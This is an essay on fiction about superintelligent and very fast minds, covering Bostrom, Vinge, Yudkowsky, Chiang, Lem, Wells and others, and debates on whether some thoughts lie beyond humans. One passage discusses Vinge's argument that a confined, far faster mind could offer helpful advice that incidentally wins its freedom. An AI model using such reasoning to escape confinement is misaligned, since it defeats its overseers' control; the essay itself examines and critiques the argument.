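# Fiction about superintelligence and fast minds

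## What are stories about superintelligent and fast minds meant to teach?

Much of the fiction about superintelligence, including novels, short stories, parables and invented scenarios about minds far cleverer or faster than any human's, is meant to teach as well as entertain. A reader can accept that a mind "thinks a million times faster than you" and grasp almost nothing of what that implies, but a story can show such a difference in speed through concrete events. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a friend drops a teacup. To an onlooker whose mind runs at ten thousand times human speed, the cup sinks toward the carpet over several hours while the friend's body slowly sets into "a frozen oops". The onlooker has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and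 take a nap.

The image is roughly right, but three hours is too long for a fall of about a metre. Ten thousand is the speed-up factor, the number of seconds of thinking a fast mind gets for each second of clock time. Clock time multiplied by this factor is subjective time, or time as the fast mind experiences it. A cup that falls one metre lands after about 0.45 seconds, or an hour and a quarter of subjective time. For the fall to last three subjective hours, the friend would have to drop the cup from nearly six metres up. At a speed-up factor of a million, the one-metre fall would last a little over five subjective days.

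The oldest of these works come from magazine science fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, classified several of them in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005). He put Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" among stories in which people amplify their own intelligence, and Charles Stross's *Accelerando* among works in which the change to a superhuman world takes years. The magazines also printed essays on the theme, and Broderick (2012) traces the idea of exponentially accelerating change to a 1961 article in *Analog* and an earlier one by Robert Heinlein in *Galaxy* in 1952. Forum parables came later, on blogs and discussion sites whose readers were already arguing about artificial intelligence. The best known is *That Alien Message* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI. Scenario stories are more recent still. They are detailed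 fictional accounts of how the near future might go, such as *AI 2027* (2025) or the tale of an AI called Sable in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

### Faster, more numerous, or better

Superintelligence means a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) required superiority in "every significant cognitive domain". A chess program doesn't qualify, even if it plays far better than any human.

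The definition doesn't specify how a superintelligence is superior, and Bostrom distinguished three forms in his book. A speed superintelligence thinks as humans do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many minds that together achieve far more than any human group. A quality superintelligence has thoughts that no human could have, even with unlimited time.

Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence* reports Bostrom's condition that a group must vastly outperform every current cognitive system across many very general domains, so a well-run company does not come close. More minds also do not always substitute for a faster one. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. Someone who searches at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people who search at normal speed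 find it only a bit sooner than one. Extra people help most when the work divides into parts that they can do at the same time. The guide also gives Bostrom's view that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. The distinction may therefore matter little over centuries, but it matters a good deal over an afternoon, which is as long as many of these stories last.

Readers most easily confuse a mind's speed with its quality. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) separates the two by imagining a dog whose thinking is sped up enormously but which is otherwise unchanged. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Vinge plainly expected the answer to be no. The dog would have far more thoughts, but it would be no closer to a proof in geometry. Vinge called a merely fast mind "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity"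 for a mind that is more than a sped-up human-equivalent one. He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. He also thought that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to the future.

Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever reach a human insight. The intended lesson is that humans may stand to some better mind as dogs stand to humans. Nobody has run the experiment, and there is at least one reason to doubt the lesson. A human with a pencil, enough paper and unlimited patience can carry out the steps of any computer program, which no dog can do. If a superintelligence is a program, a human could in principle work through its thinking line by line. On this view, a quality superintelligence is only a very fast one. The usual reply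 is that someone who needs a billion years to work through a thought has not had it in any useful sense. That seems right as far as it goes, but the reply relies on a difference in speed, which Vinge's question was meant to distinguish from a difference in kind.

Bostrom's essay similarly distinguishes speed from quality. Speed is the obvious advantage of machines, since an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. Better architectures and learning algorithms are harder to predict, he wrote, and may matter more. Quality is also harder to portray in fiction, because a writer can show speed by slowing down the rest of the world, as Bostrom did with the teacup, but has no similar technique for showing better thinking.

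### Why tell a story at all?

One reason for using fiction is that people handle very large ratios badly, though the evidence for this is mixed. In *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception*, students who estimated where numbers belong on a line missed by an average of 11.7 millimetres for millions and 22.9 millimetres for billions. An exercise combining analogy with feedback reduced the error for billions to about the error for millions. A linear visualisation did no better than the control condition. By contrast, participants in *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities* placed large numbers as accurately as small ones, but their line stopped at 100 million and they may have mentally dropped the zeros.

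So people can perhaps place a factor of a million on a number line, and only have trouble with larger ones. The ratio of times in *That Alien Message* is about sixty billion. But placing a number on a line is a weak test of understanding it. Someone could mark a million perfectly and still be surprised that the teacup takes five days. The teacup example converts the ratio into hours and naps, which may help, but the failure of the linear visualisation suggests that not every picture does. The students who improved had also received feedback, which a short story rarely gives.

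Intelligence, unlike speed, has no unit, and Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *My Childhood Role Model* that readers picture its range wrongly. In everyday life the scale seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because we deal socially only with other humans. In his lectures he drew a different scale, with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a long empty stretch to the right. He reasoned that a dull person and Einstein have the same brain parts, with perhaps some minor genetic differences, and that a chimpanzee could not tell them apart. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, one of Yudkowsky's childhood heroes, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he said that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

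Hofstadter may have had a point. Where Einstein goes depends on what the line measures. If it measures contributions to physics, the dull person and the chimpanzee are both at zero, and Einstein is far from both. If it measures brain design, Yudkowsky seems right to place Einstein close to the dull person, but a mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so a list of shared parts cannot separate the chimpanzee from the dull person. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* similarly argues that Bostrom's book uses three quite different conceptions of intelligence and gives no substantial space to defining the word. The diagram does support the more modest claim that Einstein is at the top of the range we happen to have met, which is no reason to think that nothing could be higher.

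To suggest how far the line might continue, Yudkowsky turned to science fiction, with its Jupiter Brains (computers the size of a planet), galactic overminds and "the better class of God". He immediately conceded that this was the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating an invented event as if it were an observation. He still suspected that science fiction helps people think about the future, because it loosens the assumption that the world has always contained humans and always will. But he had met people who never read science fiction and could imagine other worlds well, and fans who could not.

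He had a further reason for choosing a story, which had more to do with sympathy than scale. If he had described a superintelligence in a box, looking through a webcam, readers would have wondered how it could interpret a flat picture. They would have assumed it couldn't, because nobody had told it how, instead of putting themselves in its place and trying to work the problem out. So he gave the problem to a civilisation with thousands of Einsteins, whose efforts a human reader can join. This is clever, but it has a drawback. Readers who reason along with the scientists learn what a great many patient humans could do, but they must still take it on trust that a single machine could do the same.

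### Three jobs for a story

Philosophers call instructive stories of this sort thought experiments, imagined cases that people use to find out what follows from an idea. *Thought Experiments*, in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of the Possible, divides the usual procedure into phases: we set up a scenario, "see" what happens in it, and draw a conclusion. A thought experiment differs from a daydream because its aim is to learn something.

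An intuition pump is a thought experiment designed to produce a particular intuition. Daniel Dennett coined the term in 1980 in a reply to his fellow philosopher John Searle. Goldberg's *Intuition Pumps by Daniel C. Dennett* quotes his later definition, which describes little stories that provoke a "heartfelt, table-thumping intuition". The term sounds like an insult, and Dennett did call intuition pumps "persuasion machines" in *An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, but he also admired them. He remarked in *Intuition Pumps* that the great works of philosophy have been "technically full of holes but utterly memorable and vivid".

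*The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* explains that Dennett tests an intuition pump by turning its knobs, which means changing the details to see whether the intuition holds. If Vinge's dog gets a million years instead of a thousand, the answer is still no. If a good physicist of 1900 gets the thousand years instead, most people would expect relativity well before the end. So the intuition depends on the mind and hardly at all on the time, as Vinge wanted. It is less firm for minds in between, such as a chimpanzee or a child who never grows up. But the argument needs a firm answer about an ordinary adult compared with something better, and nobody has any experience of that case.

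A parable is a short story with a moral, in which the characters stand for something else. Parables overlap with intuition pumps, which Dennett compared to Aesop's fables. *That Alien Message* is clearly a parable, since Yudkowsky interrupts the story to state its moral.

These names describe how a story is built. How much it proves depends on the job that its author gives it, and there are three:

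1. to make vivid a claim that the reader already accepts;
2. to show that something is possible;
3. to give a reason to think that something is likely.

The teacup scene only illustrates a claim. Anyone who accepts the speed-up factor already accepts that the cup would seem to move in slow motion, and the scene gives no evidence about whether engineers could build such a mind. Few people would object to using thought experiments as illustrations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996); the controversy starts when someone uses an imagined scenario to investigate reality.

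A story must meet a higher standard to show that something could happen. Its events must be consistent with each other and with the laws of nature, and a single mistake can invalidate the whole story. But one sound example is enough. Showing that something is likely requires information about all the ways things might go, and a story follows only one.

Authors sometimes use a story that shows something could happen to argue that it always would. Vinge wanted to refute Eric Drexler, an engineer who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in their houses with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He wrote that, over years of the prisoner's own time, there is "little doubt" the prisoner could come up with helpful advice that would incidentally lead to freedom.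 The story makes a strong case that such an escape is possible. But Vinge concluded that confinement is "intrinsically impractical", which is a claim about every prison and every jailer, and the story describes only one of each. If a jailer took eight hours to consider the advice, the prisoner would wait about nine hundred years. Vinge himself guessed that a merely fast mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, so jailers who were slow enough to act might outlast it.

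## How can an author portray a mind cleverer than the author?

Vinge's prisoner is easy to imagine because he is an ordinary person with a great deal of time. Vinge found a better mind much harder to imagine, a difficulty he met as early as 1962, when he wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in his last year at high school. The magazine *Analog* printed the story four years later. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) points out that earlier stories about people joined to machines had dealt with stronger bodies, or with whether the person was still the same person. Vinge wanted to know what it would be like to think better, and he began with a chimpanzee. According to a summary by NESFA, a New England science fiction club, a computer raises the animal's intelligence to the human level, and he mainly wants to use it to read. He also looks through the government's secret files, memorises them and runs away.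 His pursuers catch him, but the reader is left wondering what the same computer would do for a person.

Vinge never wrote that sequel. He explained why in a passage from his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, which is reproduced in *Vinge's Law*, an article on Arbital, a former website of explanatory articles, many of them about AI. He had once tried "something similar" and sent it to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*. Campbell rejected it and began his reply by telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write this story. Vinge had no such trouble with the chimpanzee, because he knew from the inside what human intelligence was like. He found himself "precipitated over an abyss" when he tried to go one step beyond it.

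He concluded from the letter that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children, as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as Campbell did in his own story "The Idealists". Vinge added an option that Campbell had missed, which was to show the superman only once he is senile, as an episode of the television comedy *Quark* had done. With any of these approaches, the author never has to show a superior adult mind working at full strength.

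Yudkowsky rephrased the lesson as Vinge's Law: characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. To know how such a character would think, the author would have to be that smart too. But the law limits an author less in reporting a character's achievements than in showing the character's thinking. A novelist can write that a character proved forty theorems in a morning without having to prove any of them. When the plot depends on a particular brilliant idea and the reader expects to see it, the author must find the idea some other way or have a good reason for not showing it.

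### Weeks of work for a moment's thought

The most common method is for the author to spend more time on a problem than the character does. Arbital credits the science fiction writer Larry Niven with the observation that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are*, an episode of Writing Excuses, a podcast by working writers, assigns this method as homework. Listeners solve a character's problem off the top of their heads, spend a week thinking about and researching it, and then see how much better their later solutions are.

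Yudkowsky went further in a series of posts on writing intelligent characters. In *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, katydee (2014) recommended the series to readers of the forum LessWrong. According to Arbital's summary, Yudkowsky listed several unfair advantages authors have over their characters. An author can plant useful objects and facts in earlier chapters, while the character has to make do with whatever is at hand. An author can limit the story to problems the character can solve. An author can also decide that a plan that sounds good will succeed, although many such plans fail in real life.

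An author can make a character look cleverer than the author by starting from the answer. For example, an author who multiplies 7,919 by 6,841 gets 54,173,879. A character who glances at 54,173,879 and names its two prime factors looks like a prodigy, because finding the factors is much harder than multiplying them, and any reader with a calculator can confirm the answer. Detective stories use the same method, since Arthur Conan Doyle knew who did it before Sherlock Holmes examined the evidence.

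Yudkowsky once asked his readers to solve the problem instead. Near the end of his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2015), he left the hero surrounded by enemies, with moments to live, and gave readers sixty hours to find a way out. If they failed, the story would get a shorter and sadder ending. Together, the readers had far more time to think than the character did.

The method makes a character seem very quick, and readers can check for themselves that the answer is good. But it can't portray a quality superintelligence, because an idea that the author found in a month and the reader can follow in a minute is within human reach. Yudkowsky wrote that "You cannot get something for nothing," though he conceded that an author can sometimes get out more intelligence than went in as labour.

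### Knowing the winner but not the moves

An author who can't supply a cleverer character's thoughts can still show where they lead. Chess suggests that this is reasonable. In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5, as the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* record. Its programmers could not have listed its moves in advance. If they could, as Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains, any one of them could have played as well as the program by making the moves he expected from it. But they knew that it would try to win, and they had good reason to think that it would choose well, so they could be more confident about the result than about the moves that would produce it. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty.

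Predicting that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict its moves looks paradoxical, because the moves alone determine the result. Arbital resolves the paradox with an imaginary second opponent, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are twenty moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its move at random, weighted by the percentages you would give for its position. On any single turn you have the same expectations about both players' moves, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

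You can see the difference when one of them makes a move you thought unlikely. If RandomBlue makes it, the lottery has probably picked a bad move, and you can expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue makes it, you have reason to worry, because the program rated that move above all the others, including the one you thought best, and has probably found something you missed. Your percentages describe only where the pieces may go. You expect to lose because of what you know about how Deep Blue chooses its moves, and the percentages don't include that.

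An author can decide what the superior mind wants, have it do something that makes no sense to the other characters, and then have that action turn out badly for whoever is in its way. The effect will be familiar to anyone who has played against a much stronger opponent.

The larger the gap in ability, the more confidently one can predict the winner. Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, and a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points. An advantage of 400 rating points gives an expected score of about 91 per cent, while an advantage of 100 gives only 64. Deep Blue took 58 per cent of the points against Kasparov, too narrow a margin to treat his defeat as inevitable.

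How much of an advantage the cleverer player has also depends on the game. *What is Vinge's principle?* gives the example of noughts and crosses, where a careful child could hold a superintelligence to a draw because there are no undiscovered strategies left to find. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that a novice who can't predict a chess program's moves can still be quite sure that it won't reach out and upset the board. Fiction about superintelligence is usually set in the larger world, where nobody knows all the rules or possible moves. The cleverer side probably has its greatest advantage there, but nobody has an Elo formula to calculate its chance of winning, and a writer can't conclude from chess that its victory is certain.

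### Writing around the mind

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge portrays a superintelligence mostly through its consequences. Human researchers open an ancient archive and wake the Blight, which goes on to seize or destroy whole civilisations. The narrator admits in the prologue that describing what is happening would daunt even an omniscient storyteller. The consequences shown later include fallen worlds, the sudden death of another superhuman mind, and a galactic message network full of confident but mistaken theories. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* introduces the Blight as a "galaxy-destroying entity", and readers of the novel don't learn much more about its inner life.

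Vinge also built his rule about keeping supermen offstage into the physics of his fictional galaxy, which made room for human heroes. Bull Spec, a magazine of speculative fiction, describes his Zones of Thought as regions of space that limit how fast anything can travel and, by implication, how fast it can think. The superhuman minds live in the outermost zone, and most of the action happens further in.

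The Blight gives readers a sense of helplessness and scale, but destruction is poor evidence of intelligence, since a plague can also empty a world. To convince readers that an enemy is clever, an author has to show competent people losing despite sensible precautions, and describe those precautions in enough detail for readers to judge them. Some readers feel cheated without that detail. In Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988), the hero masters a game on which an empire bases its politics, but Banks never worked out the game in enough detail for anyone to assess a move. Yasunari Kawabata avoided this problem in *The Master of Go* by basing it on a real match he had reported for a newspaper.

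Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959) lets readers follow a mind from the inside as it grows cleverer, at least for part of its rise. The story consists of progress reports by Charlie Gordon, a man with an IQ of 68 who undergoes an experimental operation to raise it. The early reports are misspelt and barely punctuated, and readers, who are cleverer than Charlie at this stage, notice things he misses, above all that the workmates he takes for friends are making fun of him. Then his spelling improves, he works out what the jokes meant, and he soon becomes cleverer than the doctors who operated on him. He discovers that the effect won't last, and the misspellings come back.

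Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* is best at conveying that a mind may not notice what it is missing. Charlie was content with his friends until he learned that they had been mocking him, and a reader who has watched him find out may wonder what a cleverer observer would see in the reader's own life. But Keyes could demonstrate Charlie's intelligence only up to his own level. Beyond that he had to rely on credentials, as when Charlie, at the height of his powers, is shocked to learn that one of his doctors reads no ancient languages except Latin, Greek and Hebrew.

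Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) starts from a similar treatment but goes much further. Its narrator, Leon Greco, receives an experimental hormone to repair brain damage from a near-drowning, then obtains more. A hard-working author can invent his early feats, such as staying ahead of the CIA. Later he reports that he perceives whole patterns at once, and he designs a new language because existing ones can't express his thoughts. He has to tell us this in English, so he describes the language without giving a sentence of it. In the end another enhanced man, Reynolds, destroys him with a single word.

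Chiang's story gives a vivid impression of a narrator whose mind is accelerating beyond ours as he talks to us, but we can't check whether he has become more intelligent. His reports of clarity aren't enough, because people who inhale nitrous oxide also report that everything has become clear, and their notes are usually disappointing. We believe Leon because he wins his fights, so by the end Chiang is depending on results as much as Vinge was.

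In "Catching Crumbs from the Table" (2000), Chiang no longer narrated from inside the superior mind. The story is an editorial in a scientific journal, written after "metahumans" have far surpassed human science. No human has submitted original research to the journal for twenty-five years. Human scientists instead interpret the metahumans' work by translating their publications and taking apart their devices, and the editor tries to persuade them that this is a respectable career.

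Arbital's discussion of Vingean uncertainty gives some grounds for the editor's optimism, because it suggests that a superior mind need not be wholly opaque. People who found a giant alien machine could recognise metal pipes as pipes, and superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry power, without knowing what the machine was for. Chiang's editorial makes a future with metahumans feel oddly ordinary by describing funding worries and wounded pride rather than terror. But it contains no metahuman discovery that a reader could examine, and the reader can't tell how well the interpreters are doing, because only a metahuman could judge their work.

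Unlike the others, Stanisław Lem let the superior mind talk at length. The title character of *Golem XIV* (1981) is a supercomputer that the American military built for strategic planning. It loses interest in war, lectures to scholars about human beings and about itself, and then falls silent for good. In its account, intelligence comes in levels separated by barriers, and humanity is still on a low one. The lectures suggest what it might be like for a greater mind to find us mildly interesting and then lose interest, which is more unsettling than having it as an enemy.

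Lem wrote the lectures, so they are only as clever as he was. He was clever enough to make the machine largely convincing, and its tone of patient condescension helps. To suggest a mind beyond his own, he relied on the machine's silence, but readers can't tell from silence alone whether a machine has outgrown its audience or broken down.

### Where the portrayals fail

All these methods can go wrong, and the easiest mistake is to confuse intelligence with omniscience. The author knows the whole plot and lets the character know it too, so the character names the murderer or the enemy's secret plan from evidence that fits ten other answers equally well. Even a very good mind has to work from the evidence it has, and *That Alien Message* is about how far a little evidence can take it. Holmes is convincing when Conan Doyle shows the steps from the mud on the boot to the conclusion, but much less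 so when the reader thinks of other ways the boot could have got muddy.

Portraying a cleverer mind as omniscient also makes its abilities too even. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper that builds on Susan Schneider's idea of "savant AI", argues that machine intelligence is likely to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and to make surprising errors even where it excels. Such a mind could be formidable even if it never counted as a superintelligence. A writer could do a lot with a character who designs a working fusion reactor but miscounts the chairs in a room, and few of the classic stories contain a character like that.

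Another failure is the plan that works only because the author arranges it. The mastermind gets himself arrested on purpose, having foreseen which cell the police will put him in and which guard will be on duty. If such a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of going right, the whole plan works about 35 per cent of the time. With twenty steps, it works about 12 per cent of the time. A capable planner would look for fewer steps, or for steps that help no matter what the other side does, as a good chess program looks for moves that hold up against every reply. Dennett's habit of changing the details is a good test here. If one late train would have ruined the plan, the mastermind succeeded only because the author made him lucky.

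Some fictional superhumans are just human geniuses who know more facts. Charlie Gordon's languages are an example, as are the many film geniuses who play chess and recite statistics. Yudkowsky attributed Hollywood's version to laziness, because it tries to depict genius without mental effort from the writer. The habit is understandable, since facts are easy to look up and readers recognise them as a sign of intelligence, but knowing more facts doesn't give a character a different kind of mind.

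Even a writer who avoids all of this faces a dilemma. If readers can follow the superior thought, it is a thought that humans can have, and if they can't, they have only the author's word that it was a thought at all. Some results are hard to find but easy to check, like the prime factors of 54,173,879. A superhuman mind might similarly produce a proof that no human could have discovered but any mathematician could verify line by line. A story can describe such a mind in terms readers understand, but it can't include the proof until somebody has found it, so it contains no sample of the mind's work.

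### Would anything be beyond us?

The dilemma is serious only if some thoughts are beyond human reach. Vinge believed that some are. He wrote that Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could, and that once greater minds arrived, we would be in the dog's position. In his notes for *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005), he called the world after that point "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than the results of earlier technological advances.

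Greg Egan, an Australian writer whose novels are full of uploaded and artificial minds, disagrees. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he argued that humans have already crossed a threshold that puts us, in a certain sense, on an equal footing with anyone who has mastered abstract reasoning. He based this on Turing completeness, the idea in computer science that once a computer can perform a few basic operations, it can be programmed to do any calculation that any other computer can. Egan's 1988 Amiga could do whatever his 2008 iMac could, apart from responding to events in real time, if he was willing to swap floppy disks all day. He suspected that something similar holds for minds. Billion-year-old aliens would know a great deal that we don't, but we could understand it, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

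This view shapes Egan's fiction. A reader of his novel *Diaspora* remarked, in the forum discussion *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, that minds in his work can be below the human level or differ from it in endless ways, but never rise meaningfully above it. Egan therefore hardly faces Campbell's difficulty. His advanced beings can and do explain themselves, often with a good deal of physics.

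The physicist David Deutsch made a fuller case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he called human beings universal explainers. Like Egan, he starts from the universality of computation, meaning that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including whatever goes on in a cleverer brain. He then argues that understanding comes from guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and that this ability is also universal. A being that has it can understand anything explicable, so a superintelligence could not have a higher kind of understanding than ours. Other minds may have more speed and memory, but people can add to their own with tools. Deutsch thinks that insisting some things must remain inexplicable to us is much like believing in the supernatural. DYEL's *Ted Chiang's Understand*, an episode of a podcast about books, compares this theory with Chiang's story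 and asks whether the dumbest guy you know could make new advances in quantum physics. Deutsch's theory implies that he could, if he cared enough and had enough time.

Most of the replies dispute that carrying out a computation means understanding it. Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment describes a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing a word of the language. A human who works through a superintelligence's program on paper seems to be in the same position. One participant in the forum discussion accepted that a person with enough paper can execute any program, but wouldn't want to claim that "I" understand what the program does. Another had little doubt that, with infinite time and paper, someone could train a chimpanzee to simulate a human brain, but asked what that would prove.

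Reproducing a fast mind's thinking by hand would also take a very long time. If the mind performs a thousand trillion elementary steps a second and a person with a pencil performs one, the person would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the mind's thinking.

Egan can answer that he proposed learning from the aliens, as students learn relativity without being Einstein, rather than imitating them step by step. One commenter on the interview granted that Einstein could explain all his ideas, at least to people who weren't too stupid, and that a slightly cleverer alien could presumably explain itself to Einstein. This reply is sensible, but it can no longer rely on computer science. Turing completeness guarantees that we could imitate the aliens, given an impractical amount of time and memory, but not that their ideas break down into pieces small enough for a human to understand.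 That is an empirical guess about ideas, as is Deutsch's second universality, and it may be right but remains unproven.

Another of the interview's readers suggested why the pieces might be too big. Conscious understanding seems to require holding many parts of a problem in mind at once, and working memory is limited. Writing extends it, so somebody who can get reliably from one equation to the next can follow a proof of any length, but they may still miss the point. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Its first proof, in 1976, relied on a computer to check a very large number of cases. Mathematicians came to accept that the theorem is true, but many complained that they couldn't see why from the proof, which is a milder form of the problem Chiang's journal editor faces every day.

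One of Egan's critics doubted that general intelligence has a single threshold, because it would take something like a miracle for the top level to be the one apes needed to invent farming. The critic thought it simpler to suppose that there are higher levels and that we stopped at the one that gave us crops. But computers show that a top level is possible, since very simple machines are already universal and no machine can compute anything they can't. The coincidence is also less strange than it looks, because if there is a threshold, the first species to cross it will start a civilisation soon afterwards, while it is still just above the line. The same reasoning implies that we are probably among the slowest and most forgetful minds that could cross the threshold.

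A defender of Egan asked what is to dogs as dogs are to humans. The answer might be fish, but it would be odd to say that fish find dogs incomprehensible, since fish don't comprehend anything. If comprehension began with us, the step from dog to human is the only one of its kind that we know of, and one step is not enough to establish a series. This seriously weakens Vinge's comparison, but it leaves open whether there is a further step. It also doesn't help anyone who has to deal with a superior mind right away, because even Egan's patient human with a notebook would have barely started when the other mind had finished and moved on to something else.

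## How does fiction show a mind that thinks a million times faster?

An author who gives a character a faster mind, rather than a better one, can work out the consequences with a pocket calculator. Subjective time is clock time multiplied by the speed-up factor, which gives these figures:

| Speed-up factor | One second on the clock becomes | One day on the clock becomes | A subjective year takes |
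|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 100 days | 3.7 days |
| 1,000 | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 2.7 years | 8.8 hours |
| 1 million | 11.6 days | 2,700 years | 31.6 seconds |
| 10 million | 116 days | 27,000 years | 3.2 seconds |

At a speedup of 100 times, a fast mind that is asked a question on Monday has had a little over a year to think about it by Friday. At 10 million times, a person's six-second yawn lasts nearly two years for the fast mind. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a future AI that works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and he adds that the slowness of the physical world may hold it back. Most of the stories use much larger factors.

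Bostrom gave three more examples in the passage that Milan reproduces. At 10,000 times human speed, a whole brain emulation (a working copy of someone's brain in software) could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These are all about right. A book that takes six hours to read would take two seconds, a four-hour afternoon would hold about four and a half years, and an eight-hour working day would hold 913 years. Because human scholars stop to eat and sleep, 913 years of uninterrupted work is more than they would do in a millennium.

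### The world stands still

H. G. Wells wrote about greatly accelerated thought long before computers existed. In *The New Accelerator* (republished by Standard Ebooks), Professor Gibberne of Folkestone sets out to make a tonic that lets people think and move two or three times as fast, but ends up with a drug that he boasts works at "many thousand times" normal speed. Michael Main, whose catalogue of time-travel stories dates this one to the *Strand Magazine* of December 1901, puts the factor at a thousand or more.

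Professor Gibberne and the narrator each drink a dose. Gibberne then lets go of his glass, and it hangs in the air. He explains that it is falling as fast as any other glass, but has not yet been falling for a hundredth of a second. They climb out of the window and stroll among the holidaymakers on the clifftop. A bee slides through the air as slowly as a snail, the band makes a low rattle, and a man in white flannels is stuck in the middle of a wink, which looks horrible now that they have time to study it.

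Wells was fairly careful with his figures. The narrator reckons that they lived half an hour in a second or so, a factor of up to 1,800. His heart beats a thousand times a second, about 850 times its usual rate. He guesses that they are running at two or three miles a second, a thousand times the speed of a gentle jog. These figures all imply a factor of roughly one or two thousand, and only Gibberne's boast doesn't fit. Wells also noticed that anyone moving this fast would get very hot. Friction with the air scorches Gibberne's trousers, and the two men narrowly avoid catching fire.

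Seeing the crowd frozen also changes how the narrator and Gibberne feel about other people. They laugh and make faces at the passengers on a motionless coach, then feel a kind of disgust. The narrator enjoys an "exultant sense of superior advantage", and Gibberne snatches a neighbour's yapping lapdog and hurls it across the clifftop. In less than half an hour of subjective time, two respectable men have started treating their neighbours as waxworks. Wells wrote this as comedy, but later writers about AI have relied on much the same reaction.

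Bostrom's falling teacup uses the same device as the glass, but for a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's. The fall would seem to last little more than an hour, not Bostrom's "several hours", but the friend's "frozen oops" is accurate. People take about a fifth of a second to react to something unexpected, so the friend would seem to do nothing for the first half-hour. Ordering a replacement cup during the fall is more doubtful, because if the shop's web page took half a second to load, the cup would reach the carpet first.

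An error of two or three times hardly matters beside a factor of 10,000, and the scene still works. But few readers would notice the mistake without doing the arithmetic, which suggests that they come away with an impression of great slowness but little idea of how great. They would probably have accepted "several days" just as easily.

The two scenes also differ in what the fast mind can do. Gibberne's drug speeds up "heart, lungs, muscles, brain—everything", so he can grab the falling glass and put it on the table. If Bostrom's onlooker had a fast mind in an ordinary body, he would have more than an hour to plan how to catch the cup, but his arm would seem as still to him as his friend's. A program that had to work through ordinary machinery would be similarly limited, though stories in the Wells tradition tend to speed up their characters' bodies too.

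### Civilisations that overtake their observers

A world that appears frozen works for a single scene, but a longer story can show what the fast minds build. In Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" (1941), James Kidder, a biochemist on a private island, finds human science too slow. He creates the Neoterics, tiny creatures that live so fast that he can watch many generations of them. He acts as their god, setting them problems by changing their surroundings and punishing disobedience with death, and he takes their inventions. When his banker tries to use one of these inventions to seize power and sends bombers to the island, the Neoterics cover it with an impenetrable shield. The story ends with the shield still in place and the narrator uneasy about what will happen when the Neoterics decide to come out.

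Each generation of Neoterics starts where the last one stopped, so Sturgeon didn't have to make any one of them cleverer than Kidder. The reader sees their inventions but not the thinking behind them, which lets Sturgeon largely avoid the problem of writing a mind better than his own. He still had to come up with the inventions, but he could simply announce that they worked.

In *Dragon's Egg* (1980), a novel by the physicist Robert Forward, creatures called cheela live about a million times faster than humans because their bodies run on nuclear reactions, which are far faster than the chemical reactions in ours. They are the size of sesame seeds and live on the surface of a neutron star, the extremely dense remnant of a large star. When a human crew arrives in orbit, the cheela are much less advanced than humans. The crew starts sending them an encyclopaedia, and the cheela overtake the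 humans before the visit ends. They leave the humans a library of their discoveries, much of it in code so that people can still have the satisfaction of working things out.

A mind running a million times faster than a human's would live seventy-five years in about forty minutes. If a crew member hesitates for ten seconds before answering a question, the cheela wait nearly four months for the reply. Forward could therefore tell the history of a civilisation as a series of lives, while the humans above barely get through a shift. After following several generations of cheela, the reader returns to the ship to find someone finishing the same task, which conveys the ratio better than stating it would.

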